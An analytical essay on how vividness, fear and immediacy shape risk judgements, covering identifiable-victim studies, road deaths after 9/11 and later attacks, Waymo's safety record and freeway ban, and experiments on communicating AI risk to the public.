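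Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, point out that named victims differ from statistical ones in other ways. Their deaths are usually certain unless someone acts, the accident has already happened, and rescuers can save everyone in danger. Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in only one of these ways and asked people how important it was for the government to act.

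To test vividness, they described a road accident in which the injured person was either anonymous or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Of 85 people who rated both versions, 64 gave them the same rating, 13 rated the anonymous victim higher and only 8 rated the secretary higher. But a two-sentence description of a secretary is much less vivid than days of television coverage, so this was a weak test of what happened in Texas. The share of people who could be saved mattered much more. Forty-four of 86 people rated saving 25 lives higher when those were all the people who died each year at one interchange than when they were 25 of the 50,000 who died on American roads, and only 13 rated it lower.

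Other experiments suggest that people give more to a specific victim even when they don't know the victim's name or face. In a study that Deborah Small and Loewenstein published in 2003, people gave more to build a house for a needy family if they read that the charity had already chosen the family than if they read that it would choose one later. Neither group learned anything about the family.

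In the best-known demonstration, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006, *Sympathy and callousness*) paid 121 people on a university campus $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some saw a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and others read statistics about hunger in Africa. Those who saw Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

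Small and colleagues tested whether people would treat victims more consistently if they thought harder. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. The lesson made giving more consistent by reducing gifts to Rokia to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26.

Small and colleagues found a similar result without teaching people about the effect. In another experiment, people gave $2.38 when they saw only Rokia, but $1.43 when the same letter also contained the statistics. In a third, people who had just worked through arithmetic problems gave her less than people who had described their feelings about words such as "baby". Neither task changed how much people gave in response to the statistics. Small and colleagues conclude that deliberation can weaken sympathy but does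 not easily create it.

This account already had a weakness, because in the first experiment people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Their feelings did correlate more strongly with how much they gave (0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but Small and colleagues call this only suggestive.

FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat these findings, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and classes it as a failure. In Small and colleagues' first experiment, the kind of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in giving. Maier and colleagues estimated the figure at zero, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.3%. If people don't give more to a named child in the first place, there is no extra giving for deliberation to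 reduce.

A related finding has also failed to replicate. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that people gave more to a single child with a name and a face than to a single unidentified child, and that this advantage disappeared for groups of children. When researchers repeated the experiment with 2,003 Americans, identifying a single child had no detectable effect on how much people were willing to contribute. The experiments therefore no longer provide good evidence that a name and a photograph are enough to increase giving, though real campaigns may still work, because news coverage of a child adds urgency and social pressure that an online questionnaire lacks.

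### Fear as a danger approaches

The evidence that fear rises with immediacy comes mostly from studies of people waiting for something unpleasant. In experiments from the 1970s that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, researchers told people that they would receive an electric shock at a set time. Participants' heart rates and reported anxiety rose as the moment approached, although the shock had become neither more likely nor more painful.

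The rise in fear can change decisions. In another experiment Loewenstein and colleagues describe, students could agree to tell a joke in front of their class the following week for a small payment. Many who had agreed backed out when the time came, while those who had refused did not change their minds.

Experience can weaken the tendency for fear to rise as danger gets nearer. In the 1960s, Walter Fenz and Seymour Epstein measured parachutists' heart rates and found that novices' rates climbed until they jumped, while experienced parachutists' rates peaked earlier and were already falling when they jumped.

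These studies cover minutes, hours or days, and the person waiting is always the one in danger. A policymaker considering a harm that may be ten years away is in a different position. Researchers cannot bring such a harm closer in time, so they try to reduce its psychological distance, meaning how far away it feels.

### Making a distant risk feel close

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *The As-If Machine* with a writing tool that uses a large language model. A participant answers questions about their life, and the system writes the opening of a story in which a policy problem affects them. The participant continues writing the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests a phrase they can accept or ignore.

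In the first of two experiments, with 1,007 American adults, the story began with a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused by cuts to grants for training doctors. In the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the tool with an expert-written story on the same issue, and with using the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the tool changed people's answers than each alternative did.

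| Topic and comparison | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security, against an expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security, against unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The tool made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, but it clearly changed attitudes only towards satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this is because people already had firmer views about science funding. News outlets had covered science funding about 30 times as much as satellites in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the differences in people's attitudes to it. In the science experiment, the tool shifted the attitudes of people who said they knew little about the issue, but had almost no effect on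 everyone else's.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes to science funding with two questions and attitudes to satellite security with seven, and the longer set may have picked up changes that the shorter one missed. They also asked all the questions immediately after the writing task, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted.

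The tool also changes several things at once. It makes a problem more personal, adds concrete detail and has people spend six or seven minutes thinking about it. The questions on closeness included whether people could clearly imagine the effects on themselves, which is nearly a definition of vividness. So the experiments show that this combination can work but can't show how much nearness contributes.

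Some participants' comments show how detail can backfire. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was among the things people most often said had worked, but it was also among the most common complaints, because many found it hard to believe. One participant described the satellite story as "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own difficulties that they lost sight of the policy, a problem that accounted for about 13% of the substantive comments on what had gone wrong in the science experiment.

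A second trial was less successful. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) asked American parents to read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. Some parents read a factual report, some read AI-written letters written as if from a stranger living in 2050, and others read letters written as if from their own child as an adult, which used the child's name and other details the parent had supplied.

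Among the 1,654 parents who read about both futures, the letters had no detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies. On a seven-point scale, average support was 0.01 points lower among parents who read the stranger's letters than among those who read the report, and 0.05 points lower among those who read the child's. The confidence intervals make an improvement of more than about a fifth of a point unlikely. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Those who read letters were three or four percentage points more likely to donate, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

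Parents who read the letters felt more empathy for people living in 2050, but they did not see the effects of climate change as clearly less distant or uncertain, or find the futures more vivid. The results therefore don't rule out an effect of nearness. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale when the writer was a stranger and 0.30 when it was the child. This may have offset some of the benefit of greater empathy, though Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

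Uneven dropout may also have skewed the comparison. Powdthavee and colleagues had planned to analyse only people who read about both futures, which left 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. Parents who finished the letters may have differed from those who gave up, for example by being more interested in the climate to begin with.

### Fear and anger

Bad news can make people angry instead of afraid, and the two emotions affect judgement differently. Fear tends to come with uncertainty and a lack of control, and anger with confidence about who is to blame. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) therefore predicted in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* that the two would push estimates of risk in opposite directions.

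They tested this in the weeks after the September 2001 attacks, with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They made some people more afraid and others angrier by using real news reports about terrorism and asking people to write about how the events made them feel. Fear raised people's estimates of a range of risks and made them plan more precautions, while anger lowered both. The emotions people felt before the experiment showed the same pattern. Women gave higher risk estimates than men, and differences in emotion explained between 60% and 80% of that gap.

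The experiment shows that fear changes people's risk estimates, not just the weight they give them. It also makes reactions to a vivid story harder to predict. A report of a child harmed by a chatbot might frighten readers, but if it blames a negligent company, it might make them angry instead. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues' evidence suggests that angry readers could demand punishment for the company while thinking the danger to themselves smaller than frightened readers would.

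### Which property has the best support

The best-supported claim is that people give small chances of a loss too much weight even when they know the odds. Kusev and colleagues found this repeatedly, in two countries and with different kinds of loss. Their finding fits Tversky and Kahneman's earlier results with gambles. The stronger claim, that intense feeling makes people almost indifferent to probability, depends on a few hypothetical choices about shocks and side effects, and emotion may not be the main cause of the responses to those choices.

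The evidence that immediacy affects how people react is good for dangers they are about to face themselves, but thin for distant policy problems. Ashkinaze and colleagues show that a risk can feel much closer without any reliable change in what people want done about it, and their tool did not separate nearness from vividness.

Vividness is the property with the weakest support, although popular accounts of fear usually put it first. Its average effect on persuasion is probably positive but small. The effect varies widely between experiments, and its most famous demonstration has failed to replicate. A campaigner's vivid story about a danger therefore probably won't persuade people much more than a plain account would.

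## Reactions to crashes where the risk can be measured

After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a while, and some probably drove instead. This episode is the nearest thing to a real test of the fear-of-flying pattern. Driverless cars are the closest AI equivalent.

### Counting extra deaths on American roads

Nobody recorded who drove instead of flying, so researchers estimated how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks and subtracted that from the actual number of road deaths.

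Gigerenzer made the first estimate in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004). He compared the last three months of 2001 with the same months in the previous five years and found 353 extra traffic deaths. That was more than the 266 deaths on the four hijacked planes, according to Science News' *9/11’s Fatal Road Toll*.

Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, extended the count to a full year. The number of fatal road crashes had been very stable from 1996 to 2000, and in the months before the attacks it was only about nine a month above the average for those years. He therefore used the five-year monthly average plus nine as the baseline. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline, which at 1.06 deaths per fatal crash means 1,595 additional deaths.

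The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon used a comparison group to test whether people driving instead of flying had led to more road deaths. They reasoned that bad weather or dangerous roads would kill commercial drivers, such as truckers, as well as ordinary motorists, but that only ordinary motorists would be driving instead of flying. In *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2005), Blalock said that this comparison was the most important thing they did and that only non-commercial deaths had risen. They first estimated 1,200 additional deaths. In the version they published in 2009, they estimated 327 a month in late 2001 and up to 2,300 in total.

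Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan projected road deaths after 9/11 from the trend in earlier months of 2000 and 2001. They found 1,018 more deaths than expected over three months, an increase of 9%, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004).

| Estimate | Baseline | Extra deaths, first three months | Extra deaths, longer period |
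|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer, 2004 | Same months, 1996–2000 | 353 | – |
| Gigerenzer, 2006 | 1996–2000 average plus nine a month | about 336 | 1,595 in a year |
| Sivak and Flannagan | Trend in earlier months of 2000 and 2001 | 1,018 | – |
| Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon | Trends from 1994 to 2003, adjusted for weather and other factors | about 980 | up to 2,300 |

The choice of baseline therefore almost triples the estimate for the same three months. A rough calculation suggests that avoided flights can't explain the larger estimates. Air travel in October, November and December 2001 was 20%, 17% and 12% lower than a year earlier. Americans flew 773 billion passenger-miles in 2023, when air traffic was heavier than in 2001. At that level of traffic, the same falls would come to about 32 billion passenger-miles over the three months. If people had driven all those miles, two to a car, at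 the 2001 rate of about 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, roughly 240 more people would have died. Many travellers stayed at home, so the real number was probably lower.

### Fear, queues or stress

Gigerenzer argued that if people were driving instead of flying, driving should increase after the September 11 attacks but not before them, with the largest increase on rural interstates, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. Driving followed this pattern, at least at first.

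| Period | Change in miles driven from a year earlier, all roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

The table gives changes from a year earlier, so its last row compares one winter with another in which driving was already unusually high. It therefore doesn't show that traffic had returned to normal after a year, as Gigerenzer concluded. If people had gone back to their old habits, driving should have fallen by a percentage point or more. Fatal crashes did return to their earlier level after twelve months, which is better evidence that the reaction faded.

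Su, Rothman and colleagues challenged the whole account in 2009. They pointed out that American driving grew by an average of 2.91% a year between 1970 and 2004, so an increase of 2.9% was ordinary (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019, *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*). They found no significant national rise in either driving or road deaths. Deaths did rise in the Northeast, nearest the World Trade Center, and so did the rate of fatal accidents involving drugs or alcohol, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*. Su and colleagues concluded that stress had made people drive badly.

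The locations of the deaths are also better explained by stress than by avoided flights. Sivak and Flannagan found that local roads accounted for 45% of the increase. On rural interstates, people drove 4% more miles than expected, but deaths were only 1% higher. Pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths. Later evidence also suggests that upsetting news can make roads more dangerous even when people have no reason to change how they travel. Harvard Medical School's *Traffic accidents increase day after mass shooting* reports that US traffic deaths were 14.3% higher the day after a mass shooting, but did not increase after shootings in which nobody died.

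Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied to Su and colleagues in 2012 with data from every state. The reply's main result, as Ayton and colleagues report it, was that monthly driving per person rose by 27.2 miles in late 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving rose slightly more in states near New York, but the amount of highway per person mattered more. Deaths rose most in the places where driving rose most, rather than in those closest to the attacks. Su and colleagues' national test had compared only nine monthly totals, too few to detect anything but a very large increase in driving.

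Some people probably did drive instead of flying, but fear may not have been their only reason. Airports had introduced long security checks, and the government had added a security fee. *The impact of the September 11th security fee and passenger wait time* (Rossiter and Dresner, 2004) found that both diverted travellers to the roads, the delays probably more than the fee. Simon said that he and his colleagues "cannot distinguish at all" between fear and the hassle of security. Fatal road crashes returned to normal after a year although the checks stayed, which suggests that fear was a reason, but passengers may also have got used to the checks.

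All these studies use totals for states, regions or the whole country. A commentary subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* objects that such totals can't show that the people who died on the roads had decided not to fly. The increase in miles driven explains only about 185 of the 327 deaths a month in Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon's figures, so other causes may have contributed. Avoided flights therefore seem to have caused some of the extra deaths in late 2001, probably a couple of hundred at most. The often-quoted figure of 1,595 for the full year is better treated as an estimate of all the extra deaths, whatever their cause.

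Those who drove had some reason to fear flying. In October 2001 nobody knew whether more hijackings were coming, and that December a man tried to blow up an American airliner in flight. But the danger would have had to be enormous to justify driving for safety's sake. At the 2023 rates, flying becomes as deadly as driving only if about 4,100 passengers die each year, which would take a repeat of the four hijackings roughly every three weeks.

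### Madrid and London

On 11 March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. In *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005), Alejandro López-Rousseau examined whether Spaniards then switched from trains to cars, as Americans had switched from planes to cars after the September 11 attacks. Train travel fell by about 4% in March and 6% in April, but highway traffic and fatal accidents fell too. The drop in train travel lasted two months.

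López-Rousseau's train figures cover long-distance services, but the bombs hit commuter trains. Passenger numbers on the commuter lines did not recover until September, so the fear may have lasted longer than two months among the people with most reason to feel it. He also could not tell from his highway data whether commuters had started driving within the city.

He and Gigerenzer offer much the same explanations for the difference. Spaniards own fewer cars and have better public transport, and after decades of bombings by the Basque group ETA, another attack may have alarmed them less. The 2005 London attacks partly test these explanations, because Londoners had also lived through decades of bombings.

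In July 2005, bombers attacked three London Underground trains and a bus. Ayton and colleagues used travel in earlier years to predict how many Underground journeys people would have made without the attacks. Over the following nine months, passengers made 55.6 million (7.1%) fewer journeys than predicted. Cycling on a sample of main roads was 10.6% higher than predicted. Between July and December, 214 (15.4%) more cyclists than predicted were hurt or killed, while car casualties did not rise.

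Cycling in London was about 16 times as deadly per trip as taking the Underground, so anyone who switched took on more risk, as frightened flyers do when they drive instead. Security queues can't explain the switch, because the Underground did not introduce any. But Ayton and colleagues can't show that the new cyclists were former Underground passengers, and cyclist casualties were already slightly above the prediction before the bombings.

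In all three countries, people avoided whatever the terrorists had attacked. What they did instead depended on the alternatives, such as long, empty highways in the United States and bicycles in London, where driving into the centre cost £8 a day. The same level of fear can therefore lead to deaths in one place but not in another.

### How safe driverless cars are

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the best-documented driverless taxi service. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

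| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash reports and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy city streets have more crashes than quiet ones.

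Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo also raises the injury figure for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that federal researchers estimate go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the figure for serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on that measure than they are.

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo makes a city's roads safer, but it doesn't show whether a Waymo car is safer than a careful, sober driver. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, though crashes are more common late at night. And because the benchmark covers only surface streets, the 82% figure doesn't apply to freeways.

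Waymo produced these figures itself, though from crash reports that it must file with the federal government and that other researchers can check. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. The institute analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. The exception was Austin, where Waymo's cars had a higher rate than human drivers. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different period and type of crash.

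Deaths are much harder to compare because ordinary traffic, at the current national rate, would produce only about three over 271 million miles. The chance of seeing one death or none over that distance is about 19% for a fleet exactly as deadly as ordinary traffic and about 55% for a fleet half as deadly. One death would therefore be weak evidence that the cars were safer.

Even the expected three is only a rough estimate. The national rate covers rural roads and freeways as well as city streets, and it counts each death once, however many vehicles are in the crash. A company that counts every fatal crash involving its cars, including those in which another driver hits them, should expect more than three.

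Waymo avoids the problem by combining deaths with serious injuries. Its cars had three such crashes instead of 58, a difference too large to put down to luck. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. Cars that cause so few serious injuries are unlikely to kill as many people as human drivers do, but the mix of deaths and injuries could differ without changing the combined figure.

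### Fear of driverless cars

Even so, 61% of American drivers told the motoring organisation AAA in early 2025 that they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13% said they would trust one.

AAA's earlier surveys give only mixed support to the idea that vivid crashes drive this fear. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. That April, 73% of drivers were afraid, up from 63% in late 2017. The rise fits the theory, but it may not have been an overreaction. Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles, while ordinary American drivers covered more than 60 million miles for each death.

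The next notorious crash did not have the same effect. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Despite such a vivid accident, the share of drivers who told AAA they were afraid of driverless cars was 68% at the start of 2023 and 66% a few months after the crash. The largest recent increase, from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, came before the crash.

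One yearly survey could easily miss a short panic, and a national average could hide a strong reaction in San Francisco. The survey question is also a poor measure of how people weigh risk. Someone may be afraid to ride in a driverless car because they overestimate the chance of a crash, dislike giving up control, or have never tried it. After September 2001, researchers could observe what people did. A similar study here would compare how often travellers choose driverless and human-driven taxis when the price is the same and they know the crash rates of both.

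### What regulators did

Officials reacted more strongly than the public to the Cruise crash, but it took them three weeks. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise had at first shown officials footage only up to the car's first stop, leaving out the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service that December.

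The DMV let Waymo's cars keep driving in the same city. If officials had been reacting to a frightening image of driverless cars in general, they would have had much the same reason to stop Waymo.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the events of November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it. A video of the encounter spread widely online. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways.

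Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars had not hit anything. The department still called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). California has no authority over other states, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

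Waymo had already tried to fix this fault before the ban. It paused freeway rides in May and told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year, but the problem recurred. The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways, and it has set no date for their return. The cars may still use ordinary streets, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

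### Is this fear of flying again?

In *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017), the psychologists and computer scientists Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan noted that every major news organisation had covered the first death in a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in a year when about 40,000 other people died on American roads. They expected such coverage to make driverless cars seem more dangerous than they are, as it does with planes. People also lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Frightened customers might then stay away, and politicians might impose stifling rules.

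California's ban fits this account in some respects. About 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones, nearly all involving human drivers, yet no state bans human drivers from its freeways in response. Waymo's cars had hurt nobody in the incidents that led to the ban, and their overall safety record is far better than that of the human drivers who will replace them. The order also came five days after an incident that millions of people could watch on their phones.

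But the details suggest the regulators were concerned about a specific fault. They restricted one company on one type of road, after a repair had failed. The video may have hurried them, but the construction-zone problem was on record before anyone filmed it. Waymo's 82% figure was also a weak defence, because its benchmark leaves out freeways. A car that is excellent at city junctions may still be dangerous to road workers on a freeway, where it travels much faster.

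Waymo's fleet also fails differently from human drivers because its cars run similar software. A fault in one car may be present in all of them, as the three cars on Route 101 suggest, whereas one person misreading a row of cones doesn't make other drivers more likely to do the same. A state already suspends the licence of a person who keeps driving dangerously after a warning. Since one system drives every Waymo car, it makes some sense to treat the fleet like a single driver.

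Regulators rely on companies for much of what they know about driverless cars, so when Cruise withheld part of what had happened, regulators had grounds to distrust its other safety claims too. It is reasonable to be more worried after learning this, regardless of how gruesome the crash was.

The fear-of-flying account therefore explains the public's general unease better than it explains what the DMV did. Even for the public, it does not easily explain the results of the surveys taken before and after the Cruise crash. Nobody has shown that the freeway ban makes Californians safer. That depends on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers crash on freeways, and on how many of Waymo's passengers now take the freeway with a human driver instead of accepting a slower driverless ride on ordinary streets.

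## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Most AI harms have no equivalent of aviation's crash records, so researchers usually study people's reactions by writing messages, showing them to volunteers and measuring what changes. Since 2023, several teams have varied how vivid or frightening a message about AI was, or how near the harm seemed.

### Victims and statistics

Ward and Noetel, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, tested whether the identifiable victim effect applies to AI harms. They wrote short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. In the US, the UK and Australia, 1,794 people each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

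Every story raised concern, and the stories about one victim raised it slightly more. People who read the statistics scored 0.06 points lower on the concern scale than people who read about one victim (p = 0.016, confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.11). This difference was detectable only because the sample was large, and a campaigner would hardly notice it. It is consistent with the small average effect of vividness in experiments on other topics. The general rise in concern is harder to interpret, because nobody read a neutral text for comparison, and people who answer the same question twice may guess how the researchers expect their answers to change.

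Ward and Noetel argue that vividness explains the difference. Readers rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and in a statistical model, vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points. How controllable the risk seemed accounted for almost none. But they randomly assigned the kind of victim, not how vivid the story seemed. Readers may have rated a story as more vivid because it worried them, and the model's results would look the same if they did. One chart caption in Ward and Noetel's post gives the opposite result, that the single-victim stories seemed less vivid. The caption is probably a mistake, because if it were right, the model's figures would mean that vivid stories made people less concerned.

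The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was invented, whereas the others came from news reports, so a harm doesn't need a precedent to make a compelling story. But a nerve agent is also more lethal than a biased camera, and we can't tell from one story which feature made it compelling. Ward and Noetel drafted the stories with ChatGPT in June 2023, and people who have since used chatbots every day may react to them differently.

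### Fear and hope

A master's student at the University of Oxford varied the emotional tone of a message about AI risk. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article on how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group served as a control.

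The frightening article raised people's view of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the frightening article chose the highest level of risk, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose the lowest level was a third of the control group's. But readers found the frightening article less credible, which offset part of its effect.

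These readers also gave higher estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years and within ten, so the article changed their beliefs about the odds. It may also have made them give those odds more weight, as the traveller does, but the experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

Fear was less of an advantage when the student asked about policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. People supported regulation more if they felt more fear or if they believed that regulation would work, and the hopeful article was better at conveying that it would. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did.

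Because the study used only one article for each tone, some other feature of the articles could have produced these results. The student also warned that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely.

### Wording and substance

Critics of AI coverage often object to human-like descriptions, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", because these may lead people to overestimate what AI can do and to fear it more. If people react to what they can easily picture, such wording should affect how they see AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by changing the wording while keeping the content the same.

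The researchers recruited 900 Americans between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. The articles came in two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

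The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whether people feared losing control of AI and whom they blamed for harms. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 and was inconclusive on the other. They note that an effect could still build up over years of exposure.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Hou and colleagues included this "Doomsday" packet to check that a single reading session could change people's views, and it did. Readers became more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. The data on testing were about 37 times as likely if views had shifted as if they hadn't, and the evidence for a shift on AI's impact was far stronger.

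Yet the evidence on loss of control, one of the most dramatic dangers people associate with AI, was inconclusive, possibly because of the study's design. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after the reading. If the later questions on safety testing were harder to agree with, confidence would have fallen whatever people read. A similar mismatch could have hidden a real change in views on loss of control. The result for AI's impact on society is more trustworthy because that question stayed the same.

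Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with their earlier ones. They could have used the other four groups, who answered the same questions before and after, to estimate how much of the change was due to the questions. Their claim that substance matters more than style is plausible, but the experiment tested style much more rigorously than substance.

### Moving people's estimates of catastrophe

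Some researchers have asked people to estimate a probability, which is closer to the traveller's problem than rating their concern. In 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that people gave an estimate, read one of eleven short arguments and then gave a second estimate. The average first estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

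In the main poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. The average rose by only about 1.3%. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, so their ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument gave them any reason to worry.

Counterarguments had a larger effect. In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed objections beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. The answer format also mattered. People who chose from ranges, which included "under 1%", gave much lower estimates than those who used a slider or typed a number. AI Impacts calls the exercise small and scrappy, but an estimate that depends so much on the answer format is probably not a settled belief.

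The argument from expert opinion, which mentioned that experts give human extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, did the least to raise estimates. A reader of the results suggested that people who had started well above 5% may have moved towards the experts' figure. If so, they were using the probability they had been given rather than neglecting it, and the same argument could alarm someone who had started at 1% and reassure someone who had started at 25%.

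People seem to overstate how much a message has affected them. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after reading about catastrophic risks for about three minutes. That is almost four times the share who raised their estimates in the AI Impacts poll. The pilot and the poll used different materials and questions, but asking people whether they have become more worried also encourages them to say yes.

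Longer exposure to the arguments can change more people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

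The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so the median could rise by 20 points if enough people near the middle moved up one range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

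| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The pattern makes sense if the talk gave newcomers arguments that the others already knew. But newcomers may also have been more willing to defer to the speaker, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so we can learn very little from their average.

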